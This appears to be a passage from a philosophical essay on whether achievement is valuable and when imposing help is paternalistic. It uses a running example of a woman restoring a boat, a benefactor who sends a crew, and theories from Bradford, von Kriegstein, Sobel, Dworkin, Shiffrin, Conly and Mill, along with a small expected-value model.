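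Bradford explains the value of achievement with a perfectionist theory, on which it is good for human beings to develop and exercise the capacities central to human nature. As von Kriegstein sets out the argument in *Perfection and Success*, these capacities include practical reason, which we exercise by making good plans to reach our goals, and the will, which we exercise by making an intense effort to carry them out. On this theory, valuable achievements are good for us because they involve exercising both. The theory would also explain why difficulty matters, since an easy task requires little exercise of the will.

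Von Kriegstein objects that none of this requires success. A good plan carried out with the greatest effort can fail through bad luck. If Mara's shed burns down the night before the launch, she has exercised her will and her reason just as much as if it hadn't. But most people think an achievement is worth much more than a blameless failure. He quotes a local newspaper article about the Wright brothers from 1908, when they had finally worked out how to stay in the air. It praised their grit, persistence and industry, but "above all" their success.

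A perfectionist can accept this and say that whatever makes an achievement valuable is also present in a competent failure. Von Kriegstein thinks perfectionists should give this reply, but that it weakens their case. Bradford recommends perfectionism largely because it gives a single explanation for the things we already believe are good for us. If it does not explain why success is better than failure, there is less reason to accept it. This is less of a problem for perfectionists who have an independent argument for their basic principle.

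A perfectionist who gives this reply seems to have given up the achievement view, because under Portmore's division, value that would have survived the fire belongs to the process. She now holds a version of the Instrumental View in which exercising will and reason is among the things that are good for independent reasons. She can say that a crew that comes on the first night deprives Mara of 400 evenings of such exercise, though Mara could get it by working on another boat. But she has to say that a crew that rips everything out on the last night deprives Mara of almost nothing, and Lessing would presumably have to say the same.

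Two principles might work better than one. Perfectionism could explain what Mara gains by doing the work, and the Not-for-Naught View could explain what she loses if it comes to nothing. Together they would cover both the crew that comes too early and the crew that comes too late, and explain why an enthusiast has something to lose. The theory would be less unified, and an enthusiast whose boat burned would still have no sacrifice to regret. But that gap is small compared with the one left by using either principle alone, which would provide no objection to one of the crews.

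### Easy successes and how to measure effort

Portmore notes that Mozart, by some accounts, composed without effort, and says this doesn't make his symphonies any less of an achievement. But if achievements have to be difficult, and difficulty is a matter of effort, it is hard to see how the symphonies could be achievements at all. Hirji, in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, argues that views like Bradford's give the wrong results in some central cases because they concentrate on the will. She proposes that an achievement is an activity that fully exercises or expresses any of a range of human capacities. Mozart's composing would easily count, and so would the work of a master shipwright who restores a boat like Mara's without strain. The shipwright could therefore lose as much as Mara if a crew did the work for him.

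In *Effort and Achievement*, von Kriegstein (2017) defends the view that effort matters to achievement. He admits that students sometimes admire a classmate more for doing well without working, but he thinks they are admiring her ability. He also argues that effort explains why the same result can be a greater achievement for one person than for another. Swimming 1,000 metres is a greater achievement for a child than for the Olympic champion Michael Phelps because the child has to try much harder. Being less likely to succeed does not by itself make a success a greater achievement. Von Kriegstein would be less likely than the mathematician John Nash to prove a simple theorem, but if he happened on the right idea and needed no more effort than Nash, he thinks his proof would be no greater an achievement than Nash's.

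He also argues that philosophers in this debate mean different things by "effort". Bradford means exerting the will, as in getting out of a warm bed. Portmore, in his example of the sums, treats effort more as spending time and energy. So part of their apparent disagreement about whether effort matters may be a disagreement about what effort is.

The most important ambiguity in "effort" is whether it means the amount of resources a person uses or the share of what they have. Suppose one political donor gives 31 million dollars, which is 1 per cent of his wealth, and another gives 2,500 dollars, which is half of his. The first has given more, but in an obvious sense the second has made the greater effort. Von Kriegstein thinks that both kinds of effort can enhance an achievement, but that the share of their mental and physical resources a person devotes to a task is the better measure of how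 much of an achievement it is. This would explain why a weak person who uses all their strength to restore a boat achieves something that a stronger person working at half capacity does not.

It has the strange consequence that some kinds of help would shrink a person's achievement without changing anything she does. Von Kriegstein shows this by adapting an example of Bradford's, in which a fairy godmother makes a runner capable of ten times as much effort for five minutes of a race. The runner doesn't notice and carries on as before, so she uses the same amount of energy but a much smaller share of what she has. Similarly, if the benefactor slipped Mara a tonic that doubled her stamina, and she went on working exactly as before, her achievement would shrink.

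Von Kriegstein recognises that he has to specify which resources count as available. One answer would be to count only those a person knows she has. Then the secret tonic would not reduce Mara's achievement, but if the benefactor told her about it, she would have to work twice as hard to achieve as much.

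## The view that it depends on what each person wants

Mara may not care how much of her own stamina goes into the boat. If she doesn't, a preference theorist would say that the secret tonic doesn't harm her, even if it lessens her achievement. But the same tonic would harm a man who had set out to restore a boat by his own strength alone, because he would not get what he wanted.

Heathwood reports that most desire theorists think fulfilling a stronger desire benefits a person more. They agree less about whether it matters how long someone has had the desire. If only strength counts, Mara's wish on one bad evening for the job to be over could outweigh her wish since the age of twelve to restore a boat herself.

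### What exactly she wants

The crew can give Mara a restored boat, but they can't satisfy a wish to restore it herself. A wish about how a result is achieved is a process preference.

"Restore it herself" is still vague. Mara might want to do every job with her own hands, to finish without asking anyone for help, or to decide how the boat is built. If she asks a shipwright to fit the hardest planks, she won't have done every job herself, but she still makes the decisions. The secret helper also stops her from doing every job, although she never asked for help. So a benefactor who knows only that Mara "wants to do it herself" doesn't know which kinds of help to withhold.

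Economists usually assume that people care only about final outcomes, not the process that leads to them. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that preferences may also depend on the process, including who does the choosing. For example, Mara might be delighted if her father named a boat after her but would never name it after herself, even though the boat would have the same name either way.

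Mara's choices are consistent if the description of her options includes who does the work. At a boatyard, she would choose a finished boat today over the same boat in two years. When the benefactor offers her a finished boat today, she turns it down and spends two years building one. An economist who ignores the process could think she has broken the weak axiom of revealed preference, roughly the rule that if you choose A over B when both are available, you should not choose B over A on another occasion. But the later boat is a different option in each case, because she would only wait for the boatyard's boat, while she builds the other herself.

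*Valuing Processes* (2007) extends the formal theory of preference in this way and shows that the axiom can still hold, provided that preferences are separable in certain ways. Roughly, this means that how much someone cares about the process does not depend on the result. Mara's preferences may not be separable, since she might care a great deal about restoring her grandfather's sloop herself and hardly at all about who mends its trailer. An economist who could redescribe the options at will would also never find anyone inconsistent, so he needs some evidence that Mara cares about a difference before he includes it.

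### When going alone is worth it

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a preference for doing something oneself weighs against effort, delay and the risk of failure. Let R be the value to Mara of having a restored boat, S the extra value of having restored it herself, c the value she loses to the effort and delay, and p the probability that she would succeed unaided. Accepting help is worth R to her, while working alone is worth p(R + S) − c on average.

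Suppose R is 10, S is 6, c is 3 and p is 0.7. Going alone is then worth 0.7 × 16 − 3 = 8.2 to Mara and using the crew is worth 10, so she does better with the crew. She strongly prefers to do the work herself, but not strongly enough to justify a 30 per cent risk of having no boat.

If she is certain to succeed, p is 1 and going alone yields R + S − c. This is greater than R exactly when S is greater than c, so the value of the boat doesn't affect the comparison. When she might fail, a more valuable boat strengthens the case for help. With p at 0.7, she does better alone only if S is more than about 8.6.

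The benefactor could also give Mara advice that raised her chance of success to 90 per cent, or send the crew only if she failed. The table compares these options for Mara and for a woman who has no preference about who does the work.

| What happens | No process preference (S = 0) | Wants to do it herself (S = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| The crew finishes the boat now | 10 | 10 |
| She works alone, with a 70 per cent chance of success | 4 | 8.2 |
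| She works alone after advice, with a 90 per cent chance | 6 | 11.4 |
| She works alone with a 70 per cent chance, and the crew finishes if she fails | 7 | 11.2 |
| She works alone and is certain to succeed | 7 | 13 |

The crew is the best help the benefactor can offer the woman who doesn't mind who does the work. For Mara, advice or a crew kept in reserve is better than a crew that does the work. The figure for the reserve crew is based on the assumption that Mara works just as hard when she knows about it, and Yudkowsky's worry about reliable help is some reason to doubt that.

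A hedonist would set S at zero for everyone and count Mara's pride as a pleasure. Keller would let S depend on Mara's productive effort, whether or not she cares about that effort. A preference theorist has to find out the value of S from Mara, which is difficult.

### Wanting to do the work or wanting its effects

If Mara sends the crew away, it doesn't follow that S is greater than zero. She may enjoy the evenings so much that c is negative, in which case she would rather work even if she didn't care who restored the boat. She may also believe the work has good effects, such as teaching her where every bolt is before something breaks at sea, earning her the neighbours' respect, or keeping her from being indebted to the benefactor.

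We could separate these reasons by asking her to imagine getting the same effects even if the crew did the work. Suppose they left a full set of drawings and spent a week showing her every bolt. If she would then be happy to let them do the work, she wanted knowledge of the boat. If she still wanted to do it herself, we could test the next effect in the same way, and any preference left after the last one would be a process preference.

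The test depends on her imagination, because she might accept for the sake of argument that the drawings are perfect and still distrust them. Some effects also come only from doing the work herself. For example, the neighbours can respect her for restoring the boat herself only if she does, unless they are mistaken about who restored it.

*Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* leaves open whether instrumental desires, which are desires for something as a means, should count toward welfare. This is partly because they are hard to distinguish from desires for something for its own sake, and partly because they may not exist.

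Even without settling this, the benefactor can make some progress by finding out whether Mara would accept a substitute. If she wants to know her boat well, he can send drawings with the crew, but if she wants to have restored it herself, nothing he sends can replace that.

### Counting one want twice

If Mara wants to restore the boat and also wants it to be restored, she can't fulfil the first want without fulfilling the second. So if we add up the wants she fulfils, we may count one success as two.

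Greaves and Lederman reject theories that only count fulfilled desires, because such theories ignore how strong the desires are. On these theories, getting a good job but no bicycle would be no better than getting a bicycle but no job. They suggest using preferences instead. Each preference compares two things, so a person ranks what she desires more strongly higher. Mara can rank three situations: she restores the boat, the crew restores it, or nobody does. R is then the gap between the crew restoring it and nobody restoring it, and S is the gap between the crew restoring it and Mara restoring it herself. Nothing counts twice, because the gaps don't overlap.

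One way to compare the sizes of the gaps is to use gambles. Suppose that, leaving the effort aside, Mara is indifferent between getting the crew's boat for certain and a 62.5 per cent chance of a boat she restored herself, with no boat otherwise. Then R is 62.5 per cent of R + S, which fits the figures of 10 for R and 6 for S. Greaves and Lederman note that it is controversial whether ratios obtained from gambles are also ratios of well-being.

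The benefactor can still double count if he words his questions carelessly. If he asks Mara what finishing the boat would be worth to her, she may say 16, because she pictures finishing it herself and so already includes the 6 for doing so. If he then adds the 6 again, going alone with a 70 per cent chance of success appears to be worth 0.7 × 22 − 3 = 12.4, which is more than the 10 from using the crew. The correct figure for going alone is 8.2, so using the crew is better.

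In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, Sobel (1998) describes a better question, which is, very roughly, how much more it matters to a person that she cause or witness something than that it merely happen. Mara's answer about causing it would be S. She should count her pride only once, since she could easily include it in S and then also subtract it from c.

### Not knowing which want she has

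Until the benefactor turned up, Mara didn't need to distinguish between wanting to have a restored boat and wanting to restore one herself, because every evening of work in the shed brought her closer to both. She may not know which she wants, or how much.

Mara may also have to answer before she has finished making up her mind, which Sen calls "decisional inescapability." If the crew needs an answer by nine o'clock, what she says at nine is only weak evidence of a settled preference.

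Suppose she is certain to succeed alone, c is 3, and she thinks S is equally likely to be 0 or 6. Going alone would then be worth either 7 or 13, for an average of 10, which is what she would get from the crew. But she can still call in the crew after another month's work, whereas she can't restore a boat that the crew has finished. Suppose also that the offer stays open, that accepting it a month later is worth 0.2 less to her, and that by then she knows what she wants. If she waits, she can expect (9.8 + 13) / 2 = 11.4. She therefore has a good reason to wait, and so does the benefactor if he is as unsure as she is.

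The argument fails if Mara would learn nothing from the month. She may have no settled preference to discover, and might come to prefer whichever option she got.

Mara's behaviour might not settle the question either. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it, and proposes to use this distinction to decide which desires matter to welfare. Mara might go to the shed every evening and turn away every crew out of stubbornness, without being attracted to the idea of having restored the boat herself. If only attraction counts, her refusals don't show that she would lose anything by being helped.

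### Wants that are not about her own good

People also want things that don't seem to benefit them. Greaves and Lederman give the example of preferences that lead people to donate to charity. They say that a preference theorist should count only self-regarding preferences, but that deciding which preferences are self-regarding is a subtle matter.

Suppose Mara wants to restore the boat herself only because she promised her father she would. She would much rather be sailing, but she wants very much to keep her promise. Her wish looks self-regarding, since it is about what she does, but it is not obvious that keeping the promise makes her life go better for her.

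Sobel discusses the philosopher Mark Overvold's view that a desire bears on someone's welfare only if its fulfilment logically requires her to exist at the time and if she has the desire because of her own involvement. On this view, wanting your spouse to be happy does not bear on your welfare, but wanting to be the cause of that happiness does.

On this view, the wish for patients to recover doesn't count toward the welfare of the researcher whose rivals find the cure first, because that wish isn't about her. Her welfare depends on how much more she wanted to find the cure herself, and the rival laboratory prevented her from doing so.

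But Overvold's test gives the wrong answer about Mara's promise. As Sobel points out, keeping your promises and doing your duty also require you to exist, and we don't normally think of them as self-interested goals. He suspects the test also leaves out some things that matter to a person's welfare, such as whether her estate is well managed after her death.

Suppose someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it is. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* argues that this doesn't benefit him because it has no effect on his lived experience, and not, as some theorists hold, because the desire isn't about his own life. If so, a preference theorist may have to agree with the hedonist about the secret helper. Mara's wish to do all the work herself is about her own life, but she never notices that the helper has frustrated it.

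### Letting Mara decide what counts

Many consequentialists hold that we should take a person into account by promoting her welfare. Sobel argues that they face a dilemma even if someone manages to draw the line.

If all of a person's preferences count toward her welfare, whatever she most prefers is best for her, and she can never knowingly sacrifice her own good for something else. Counting every preference also puts fair-minded people at a disadvantage. Sobel adapts a case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard in which Iago wants a whole cake and Desdemona wants to split it evenly because that would be fair. A compromise between their preferences gives Iago three quarters. If Desdemona accepts this as fair and so comes to prefer it, the next compromise gives him seven eighths, and her share keeps shrinking toward nothing.

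If only some of a person's preferences count toward her welfare, then anyone who promotes only her welfare ignores some of what she cares about, possibly what she cares about most. For example, she might rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest than give her career an important boost, even though she doesn't believe that saving the forest would be better for her.

Sobel proposes instead the autonomy principle, which holds that a well-informed person should decide for herself which of her concerns receive the moral weight she is due, knowing how others will combine them with everyone else's. He compares ignoring her decision to what a cheeky waiter does when a customer orders salad. The waiter asks what the customer would want if health were no concern. The customer says ice cream, so the waiter brings it and claims to have given him what he wanted.

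On this principle, the benefactor should ask Mara what to promote on her behalf. If she chooses her promise to her father, that counts against sending the crew, even if the crew would make her life go better. If she says she would rather the benefactor repaired the village lifeboat, he should count the repair as her share of his concern.

Sobel says that someone's goal might be to accomplish something without asking for any help. The autonomy principle would give this goal no weight, though achieving it could clearly affect how well her life goes. He takes this to show that the principle is not an account of welfare. But Mara can ask people to keep out of her shed without asking them to help with the boat, so the principle could still protect most of what she wants. It would leave her unprotected only if she were too proud to ask for anything, even to be left alone.

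Amartya Sen raises a different objection, which Sobel considers powerful. Others shouldn't ignore an idealist's well-being just because she is ready to sacrifice it for a cause. Sobel replies that perhaps a person's basic needs should always count, whatever she says. On that view, if Mara asked the benefactor to think only of the lifeboat and then cut her hand badly, he should still count her need for a doctor. Sobel would also question her choice if she left out her own interests because others had taught her that they didn't matter.

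### Helping by preferences or by welfare

Suppose the benefactor has money to spend for Mara's sake, and she would rather he spent it on the lifeboat than on her. If he goes by her preferences, he repairs the lifeboat, but if he goes by her welfare, he may pay for a sailing holiday instead. She might prefer the holiday to nothing and still be annoyed that he didn't follow her preference, since it was well informed and harmed nobody.

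She could complain that he was imposing his own idea of what is good for her. He could reply that his idea was right, unless he believes that nothing is good for people independently of somebody's attitudes. In that case, he is choosing among her wants by his own standard, not hers, and he can't justify that standard by appealing to something independent of anyone's attitudes.

Going by preferences has its own problems when the benefactor tries to be impartial. Suppose a great many strangers want professionals to finish Mara's boat, although they will never see it or learn what happened to it. If he gives everyone's preferences equal weight, enough strangers could outweigh Mara, and he would have to send in the crew. He could avoid this by counting only people's preferences about their own lives, but then he would also have to ignore what Mara wants for the lifeboat.

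The two approaches often lead to the same decision about the boat. If Mara is genuinely attracted to the idea of restoring it, is certain to succeed, and would gain more from doing so than she would lose through the effort and delay, then under both approaches the benefactor should keep the crew away. But if she is doing the work only to keep her promise, a benefactor who goes by her preferences still leaves the boat alone, while one who goes by her welfare has a reason to finish it if keeping the promise does nothing for her.

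He could also use both, deciding by his own view of what is good for people which gifts he is willing to pay for, and letting Mara refuse any of them. She might then get timber or lessons when she would have preferred a lifeboat, but she would not find her boat finished when she had wanted to finish it herself.

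## The objection that imposed help takes over what is another's to decide

Mara could agree with the hedonist that she would be better off if the crew finished the boat and she started another, and even admit that she doesn't particularly want to fit the planks herself. She might still be furious with the benefactor because the boat was hers and nobody asked her.

*Identity Threat* describes a similar complaint. Tina thinks she is better than Ursula at choosing where Ursula should study, and steps in to influence the choice. Ursula may agree that Tina is the better judge of courses, but she is unlikely to agree that this entitles Tina to guide a decision that mainly concerns Ursula. Similarly, a strong chess player watching your game isn't entitled to move your pieces, even if doing so would help you win sooner.

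Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, thinks that people who resent this sort of treatment usually object to the helper's distrust of their ability to look after their own interests, to his taking over something they should control, or to both. The two often occur together, but the benefactor can sincerely tell Mara that he admires her joinery and never doubted that she would finish, and she can believe him and still object that he took over. Conversely, a neighbour who predicts every evening that she will ruin the keel insults her without taking over anything.

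### Two definitions of paternalism

In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin starts from John Stuart Mill's principle in *On Liberty* that people may interfere with someone's liberty only to protect others. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Paternalism*, he proposes that an act is paternalistic when it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without her consent, and is done only because the person doing it believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

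Sending in the crew meets the second condition, and it meets the third if the benefactor had no other motive. The first is harder to judge. Dworkin's clear examples of interference are threatening bodily compulsion, lying, withholding information that someone has a right to, and imposing requirements. The benefactor did none of these when he sent in the crew. The crew did enter Mara's shed without permission, but that would be true whatever work they did there, and it isn't her main complaint. She can still sail the boat, sell it or restore another one. She has lost only the option of restoring this one, and it is debatable whether removing that option interferes with her liberty or autonomy.

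Dworkin finds some cases of this kind difficult. In one, a father who doubts his daughter's financial sense leaves her share of his money to another child, with instructions to spend it in her interests. The daughter had no legal claim to the money, so he doesn't seem to have interfered with her liberty or, on most accounts, her autonomy. Mara has a stronger objection than the daughter because she owned the boat. But when the benefactor secretly pays the timber merchant to charge Mara half price, her position is closer to the daughter's, since she had no claim to any particular price.

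The philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed a definition in 2000 that doesn't mention liberty. As Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, sets it out, A treats B paternalistically when A's behaviour meets four conditions:

- A aims to affect B, or the matters that are legitimately B's to control, or to avoid affecting them.
- A substitutes A's own judgement or agency for B's.
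- The behaviour concerns B's own interests, or matters legitimately within B's control.
- A acts on the grounds that A's judgement or agency is, or is likely to be, superior to B's in some respect.

Mara's case fits this definition more easily. The restoration was hers to control, the crew did the work in her place, and the benefactor sent them because they could do it faster. Their agency only has to be superior "in some respect", so the definition applies even if he didn't believe she would have failed.

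But whether he meets the fourth condition depends on his grounds. If he just likes giving people boats, and never considered whether he or Mara was better placed to get this one finished, he may not meet it. Fox also discusses a definition by Jonathan Quong that is less likely to cover the benefactor, because it requires a negative judgement about someone's ability to make the right decision or to manage a situation in a way that advances her own good. The benefactor makes no such judgement about Mara's joinery, but he might doubt her ability to decide whether to accept a crew, which would explain why he didn't ask.

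The definitions also differ over whose good the helper must promote. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a man at a conference is asking an important question badly. A colleague cuts in and asks it much better, because she thinks she has a better command of it and wants to hear it put properly. Shiffrin counts this as paternalist even if the colleague isn't trying to help him. Fox finds that label odd and would limit it to actions done for the sake of the person whose place the paternalist takes.

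Suppose a neighbour finishes Mara's boat because he is a better joiner and can't bear to see a handsome sloop out of the water, not because he cares about Mara. He is a paternalist by Shiffrin's definition but only a meddler by Dworkin's and Fox's. Mara could still complain that he took over her boat, just as she could about the benefactor, so Shiffrin's definition is more useful for identifying what she objects to.

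Fox also considers how much we should blame the helper. He argues that paternalism carries no special insult. People are insulted by a lack of respect for them as agents, which they can suffer in many other ways, and a paternalist who acts out of genuine concern has a partial excuse. So Mara might reasonably be less angry with the benefactor than with the neighbour. Fox adds that such disrespect can hurt more when it comes from someone who cares about us, because it also threatens the relationship. Mara might find it easier to forgive a wealthy stranger for sending in the crew than to forgive her father.

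### Presents and takeovers

Helping someone without her agreement is not always objectionable, since it isn't wrong to give surprise presents. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, uses presents to work out what the objection to imposed help should be. She is responding to the philosopher Daniel Groll, who proposes that a competent adult has a right that no one else act only or mainly for his good. Sheintul imagines a woman who buys a colleague a book for his birthday, knowing that he likes to read. On Groll's proposal, she seems to infringe the colleague's right simply by trying to please him.

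Groll answers that we can normally presume our kindness is welcome, and so that the other person has implicitly authorised it. Sheintul doesn't think this is enough. Someone who infringes a right for a good reason still owes something afterwards, such as an apology, and the woman with the book has nothing to apologise for.

Sheintul then changes the case so that the man has said he doesn't enjoy reading and doesn't want a book, but his colleague gives him one anyway because she thinks he is missing out. Here she does wrong him, since it was up to him whether to receive such a present and she ignored his decision. Sheintul concludes that if paternalism infringes any right, it is a right against others taking over decisions that are legitimately one's own. She leaves open whether people have this right. If they do, it can give way in exceptional circumstances.

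Giving Mara a bandsaw for her birthday is like the first book, and sending a crew after she has refused is like the second. If the benefactor sends the crew without asking her, the case is in between, because she hasn't made a decision for him to ignore. But the crew still made many decisions for her, including which fastenings and paint to use and which of her grandfather's planks to keep. The fact that she never refused might excuse giving her a bandsaw, which she can return or leave in its box, but it does little to excuse sending the crew, because she can't undo their work on the boat.

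### Correcting means and overriding ends

The benefactor might answer that he carried out Mara's decisions. He finished the boat she had planned, down to the colour of the trim, and changed only how it came to be built.

This answer relies on Dworkin's distinction between weak and strong paternalism. Begon notes in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that others call these means and ends paternalism. A means paternalist is willing to interfere when people choose means likely to defeat their own ends. An ends paternalist is also willing to interfere when he thinks the ends themselves are mistaken. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin illustrates this with a man about to jump out of a window. If the man believes he will float to the ground, a means paternalist may restrain him. If he is jumping because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, only an ends paternalist may.

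It seems easier to justify correcting someone by her own standards than by somebody else's. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* compares two medical cases. In one, a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it, because society regards the patient's religious beliefs as mistaken. In the other, a man paralysed in a riding accident asks the hospital to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life. An intern thinks the hospital should refuse his request because the trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by. She may be wrong about him, but she is appealing to his own values.

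In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) defends coercion as a way to help people achieve their own goals. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, and require people to save more. She argues that we value freedom of choice because we think we are rational enough to run our own lives, but psychology and behavioural economics show that we often reason badly and so fail to get what we want. She also argues that education and incentives don't help enough. About one in five American adults smoked when she was writing, and she thought that most of them probably wished they didn't and that a ban would give them what they wanted.

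Her simplest example is a man about to drink antifreeze that he thinks is a sports drink. If he won't believe a warning, she would pull his arm away. She thinks many other choices are like this, and that nobody has found a clear line between the errors we may prevent and those we may not. That leaves us to compare the benefits of each intervention with its drawbacks, including the psychological burden of being interfered with.

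This argument gives the benefactor limited support. It concerns people whose errors keep them from their goals, and Mara would have reached hers. Conly also has obvious and serious harms in mind, and wants governments to prevent them by law. She expressly doesn't want individuals to "roam the planet" interfering with one another, much as the benefactor does. He could compare Mara to the man with the antifreeze if the sternpost were rotten and she meant to launch anyway, convinced that the survey was a fraud. The comparison is weak when the boat is merely slow to finish.

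A more general reply to Conly is that choosing the means may be part of the goal. If Mara wants to restore the boat herself, the crew isn't a quicker way to get what she wants. The benefactor has changed the end by changing the means, so he is an ends paternalist without realising it. Dworkin's examples already allow for this. Making someone wear a seat belt is means paternalism if he prefers safety to convenience, but making a motorcyclist wear a helmet is ends paternalism if he prefers the wind in his hair to safety.

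Conly could answer that people may claim this about anything they are reluctant to give up. Fox describes a man called Angus who has decided to stop smoking, having tried before and failed. Every morning during the first week, when temptation is worst, his brother Malcolm buys every carton of Angus's favourite brand in the local shops. Malcolm has helped if Angus wants healthy lungs, but he has ruined the test if Angus wanted to prove that he could walk past a packet without buying it. Angus would probably have failed that test, though, and he may well care more about his lungs. In Mara's case, there is no likely failure to weigh against her wish to do it her own way.

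If Mara might fail, the objection depends on what she and the benefactor disagree about. In the earlier model, she did better with the crew when she had only a 70 per cent chance of succeeding alone. If she accepts the model's values but goes alone because she thinks she is certain to succeed, a means paternalist can object that she has made a factual mistake. But suppose she knows the odds and says that restoring it herself is worth an extra 10 to her, not 6. Going alone is then worth 0.7 × 20 − 3 = 11, which is more than the 10 from using the crew. A benefactor who sends in the crew because he thinks she shouldn't care that much is overriding her ends, even if he says he is worried about the risk.

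### Refusing help for someone's own good

Now suppose Mara asks the benefactor to have his shipwright fit the three hardest planks, and he refuses because he thinks she should learn to rely on herself. He has stayed out of her shed, as she wanted, but she may feel as patronised as she did when the crew came.

Dworkin's definition covers omissions as well as acts. But the omission still has to interfere with Mara's liberty or autonomy, and she has no more claim on the shipwright than the child had on her father's money. Shiffrin's definition seems to apply straightforwardly. The benefactor thinks he can judge better than Mara whether help would be good for her, so he has substituted his judgement for hers in a matter that concerns her interests.

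Tsai gives everyday examples of refusing someone for their own good. Someone won't drive a friend to the corner shop for cigarettes, or ignores his sister's request to stop at the liquor store because he fears she will become dependent on alcohol. These refusals are meant to prevent serious harm. The benefactor only wants to improve Mara's character, so his refusal is harder to defend.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the achievement view. If achieving things is good for Mara, the benefactor appears to have a reason, for her sake, to turn down her request. But the more he acts on that reason, the more he treats her as unable to judge how to spend her own evenings. Someone can think Mara would be better off fitting the planks herself without thinking anybody should make her do it.

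The benefactor might say that he is protecting Mara's independence. Dworkin notes that people sometimes defend restricting someone's autonomy now by arguing that she will have more later, for example when they stop her taking a drug that would destroy her mind. Help can also reduce a person's autonomy, though less severely, if she comes to depend on it. The benefactor would have some grounds for concern if Mara called the shipwright for tasks as simple as sharpening a pencil, but calling him for three difficult planks in two years is not evidence of a problem.

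Whether his refusal is paternalistic depends on his reason for it. It would not be if he needed the shipwright elsewhere or didn't want to pay for him. Nor would a teacher's refusal be paternalistic if Mara had signed up for lessons and told him not to do any of the work for her, since he would be following her instructions. So the objection to paternalism implies that the benefactor shouldn't withhold the planks on the grounds that he knows better than she does how she ought to live, but not that he owes them to her. If he is worried, he can tell her so and let her decide.

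Mara's father might be able to say no where the benefactor can't. Tsai argues that a close relationship can make paternalism easier to justify because it brings shared history, knowledge of each other, joint projects and mutual trust. If her father taught her to use a plane, and the two have spent years telling each other to stop making excuses, she may expect him to say "do it yourself", though he could still go too far.

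### A people that must free itself

Mill defended a refusal of this kind between nations in "A Few Words on Non-Intervention" (1859). He argued that a free country generally shouldn't help another people overthrow an oppressive government if the oppressors were that people's own rulers. In his view, the only reliable sign that a people was ready for free institutions was that enough of them would face hardship and danger to win freedom. He thought that freedom won for them by outsiders wouldn't last, and that a people who lacked the qualities needed for freedom were most likely to develop them in the struggle to win it.

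Most of this argument is about results. Mill doubted that a foreign army could give a people freedom as sound as freedom they had won themselves, whereas the crew can give Mara a boat as sound as one she built. Someone who holds the result view can agree with Mill if he is right about the facts.

On a different argument, closer to Mara's complaint, outsiders should stay away because a people's government is its own affair, even if the freedom they brought would last for centuries. But a people, unlike Mara, doesn't have a single mind. It includes the rebels who ask for help, those who support the government, and those who just want the shooting to stop. If the outsiders keep out, whoever controls the artillery may make the decision instead of the people.

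The obvious objection to Mill is that his rule abandons people who cannot free themselves, however willing they are to fight. Mill recognised this when the force against them was foreign. He thought it would have been honourable for England to threaten to help the Hungarians in 1849, when Russia sent troops to help Austria crush their uprising. But a tyrant's own loyal army can be just as impossible to defeat, so it is hard to see why only foreign troops should make the difference. Mill also denied the rule's protection to peoples he considered barbarous, and he used this exception to defend British rule in India.

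Mara avoids the objection because she can finish her boat. The peoples most like her are those who would eventually win on their own, and Mill's rule is most plausible for them. Even so, Mara would only miss two summers of sailing if the benefactor left her alone, whereas if a foreign power left a people alone for two years, some of them might spend that time in prison or die before it ended.

### Whether Mara has lost any welfare

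Whether imposing help can in itself make someone worse off depends on what her good includes. If it consists of things like health, income and a long life, Dworkin says, then whether the help benefited her looks like a factual question. But if it also includes being respected as an independent agent, or having others not interfere with her autonomy, the question is partly normative. On a list like Hooker's, which includes autonomy, the crew might reduce Mara's welfare somewhat even if she enjoyed every day of sailing. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further, holding that nothing can make a person's life better unless she endorses it.

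There are two reasons to think this doesn't fully capture the objection. First, if autonomy were only one of the things that are good for Mara, the benefactor could take some of it away to give her more. Suppose she is about to borrow against her house to pay for teak. If he finished the boat tonight, he could save her from ten years of debt and leave her with many more choices than the one he took. She could agree with his calculation and still say the debt was hers to take on.

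The second reason is that she may have a complaint even when he was right to act. Imagine that the shed catches fire while she is away, and he breaks the lock and drags the boat out. She is better off, and would have been distraught if he had done nothing. He still owes her an explanation for going in, and it would be strange for him to think the boat's value excused him from giving one. We would expect this on Sheintul's account of rights, because someone who permissibly infringes a right still has obligations afterwards. If only Mara's welfare mattered, he would owe her no explanation, since she ended up better off.

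So the objection is at least partly about authority, which is why even a hedonist can make it. An objective-list theorist can add that the crew made Mara's life slightly worse.

### When the benefit is large enough

Philosophers disagree about whether benefiting a person can ever justify taking over her decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantians often think it can't, because overruling a competent adult treats her as a means to her own good. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg held that harm to oneself is never a good reason for the criminal law to prohibit substantially voluntary conduct, but is always a good reason to prohibit conduct that isn't substantially voluntary. But Begon finds that even committed anti-paternalists usually treat their objection as a presumption, and that Mill and Feinberg both allowed a ban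 on selling oneself into slavery.

If it is a presumption, we need to know what can outweigh it. Tsai reports that discussions usually focus on how serious and how likely the harm is, and on how far the person's judgement is impaired. In Mill's well-known example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no way to warn him in a language he understands. We may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge. Similarly, suppose the benefactor discovers at dawn that the sternpost is rotten, and Mara's friends are already rolling the boat down the slip while she is on her way. He can put a chock under the trailer, taking over for twenty minutes before leaving the decision to her.

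Begon also discusses a view on which a person's autonomy gives others a reason not to act on their distrust of her judgement, even if the distrust is justified. The benefactor might know from long experience that Mara makes terrible decisions about boats. On this view, he could still tell her what he knows and try to persuade her, but her record would not be a reason to overrule her.

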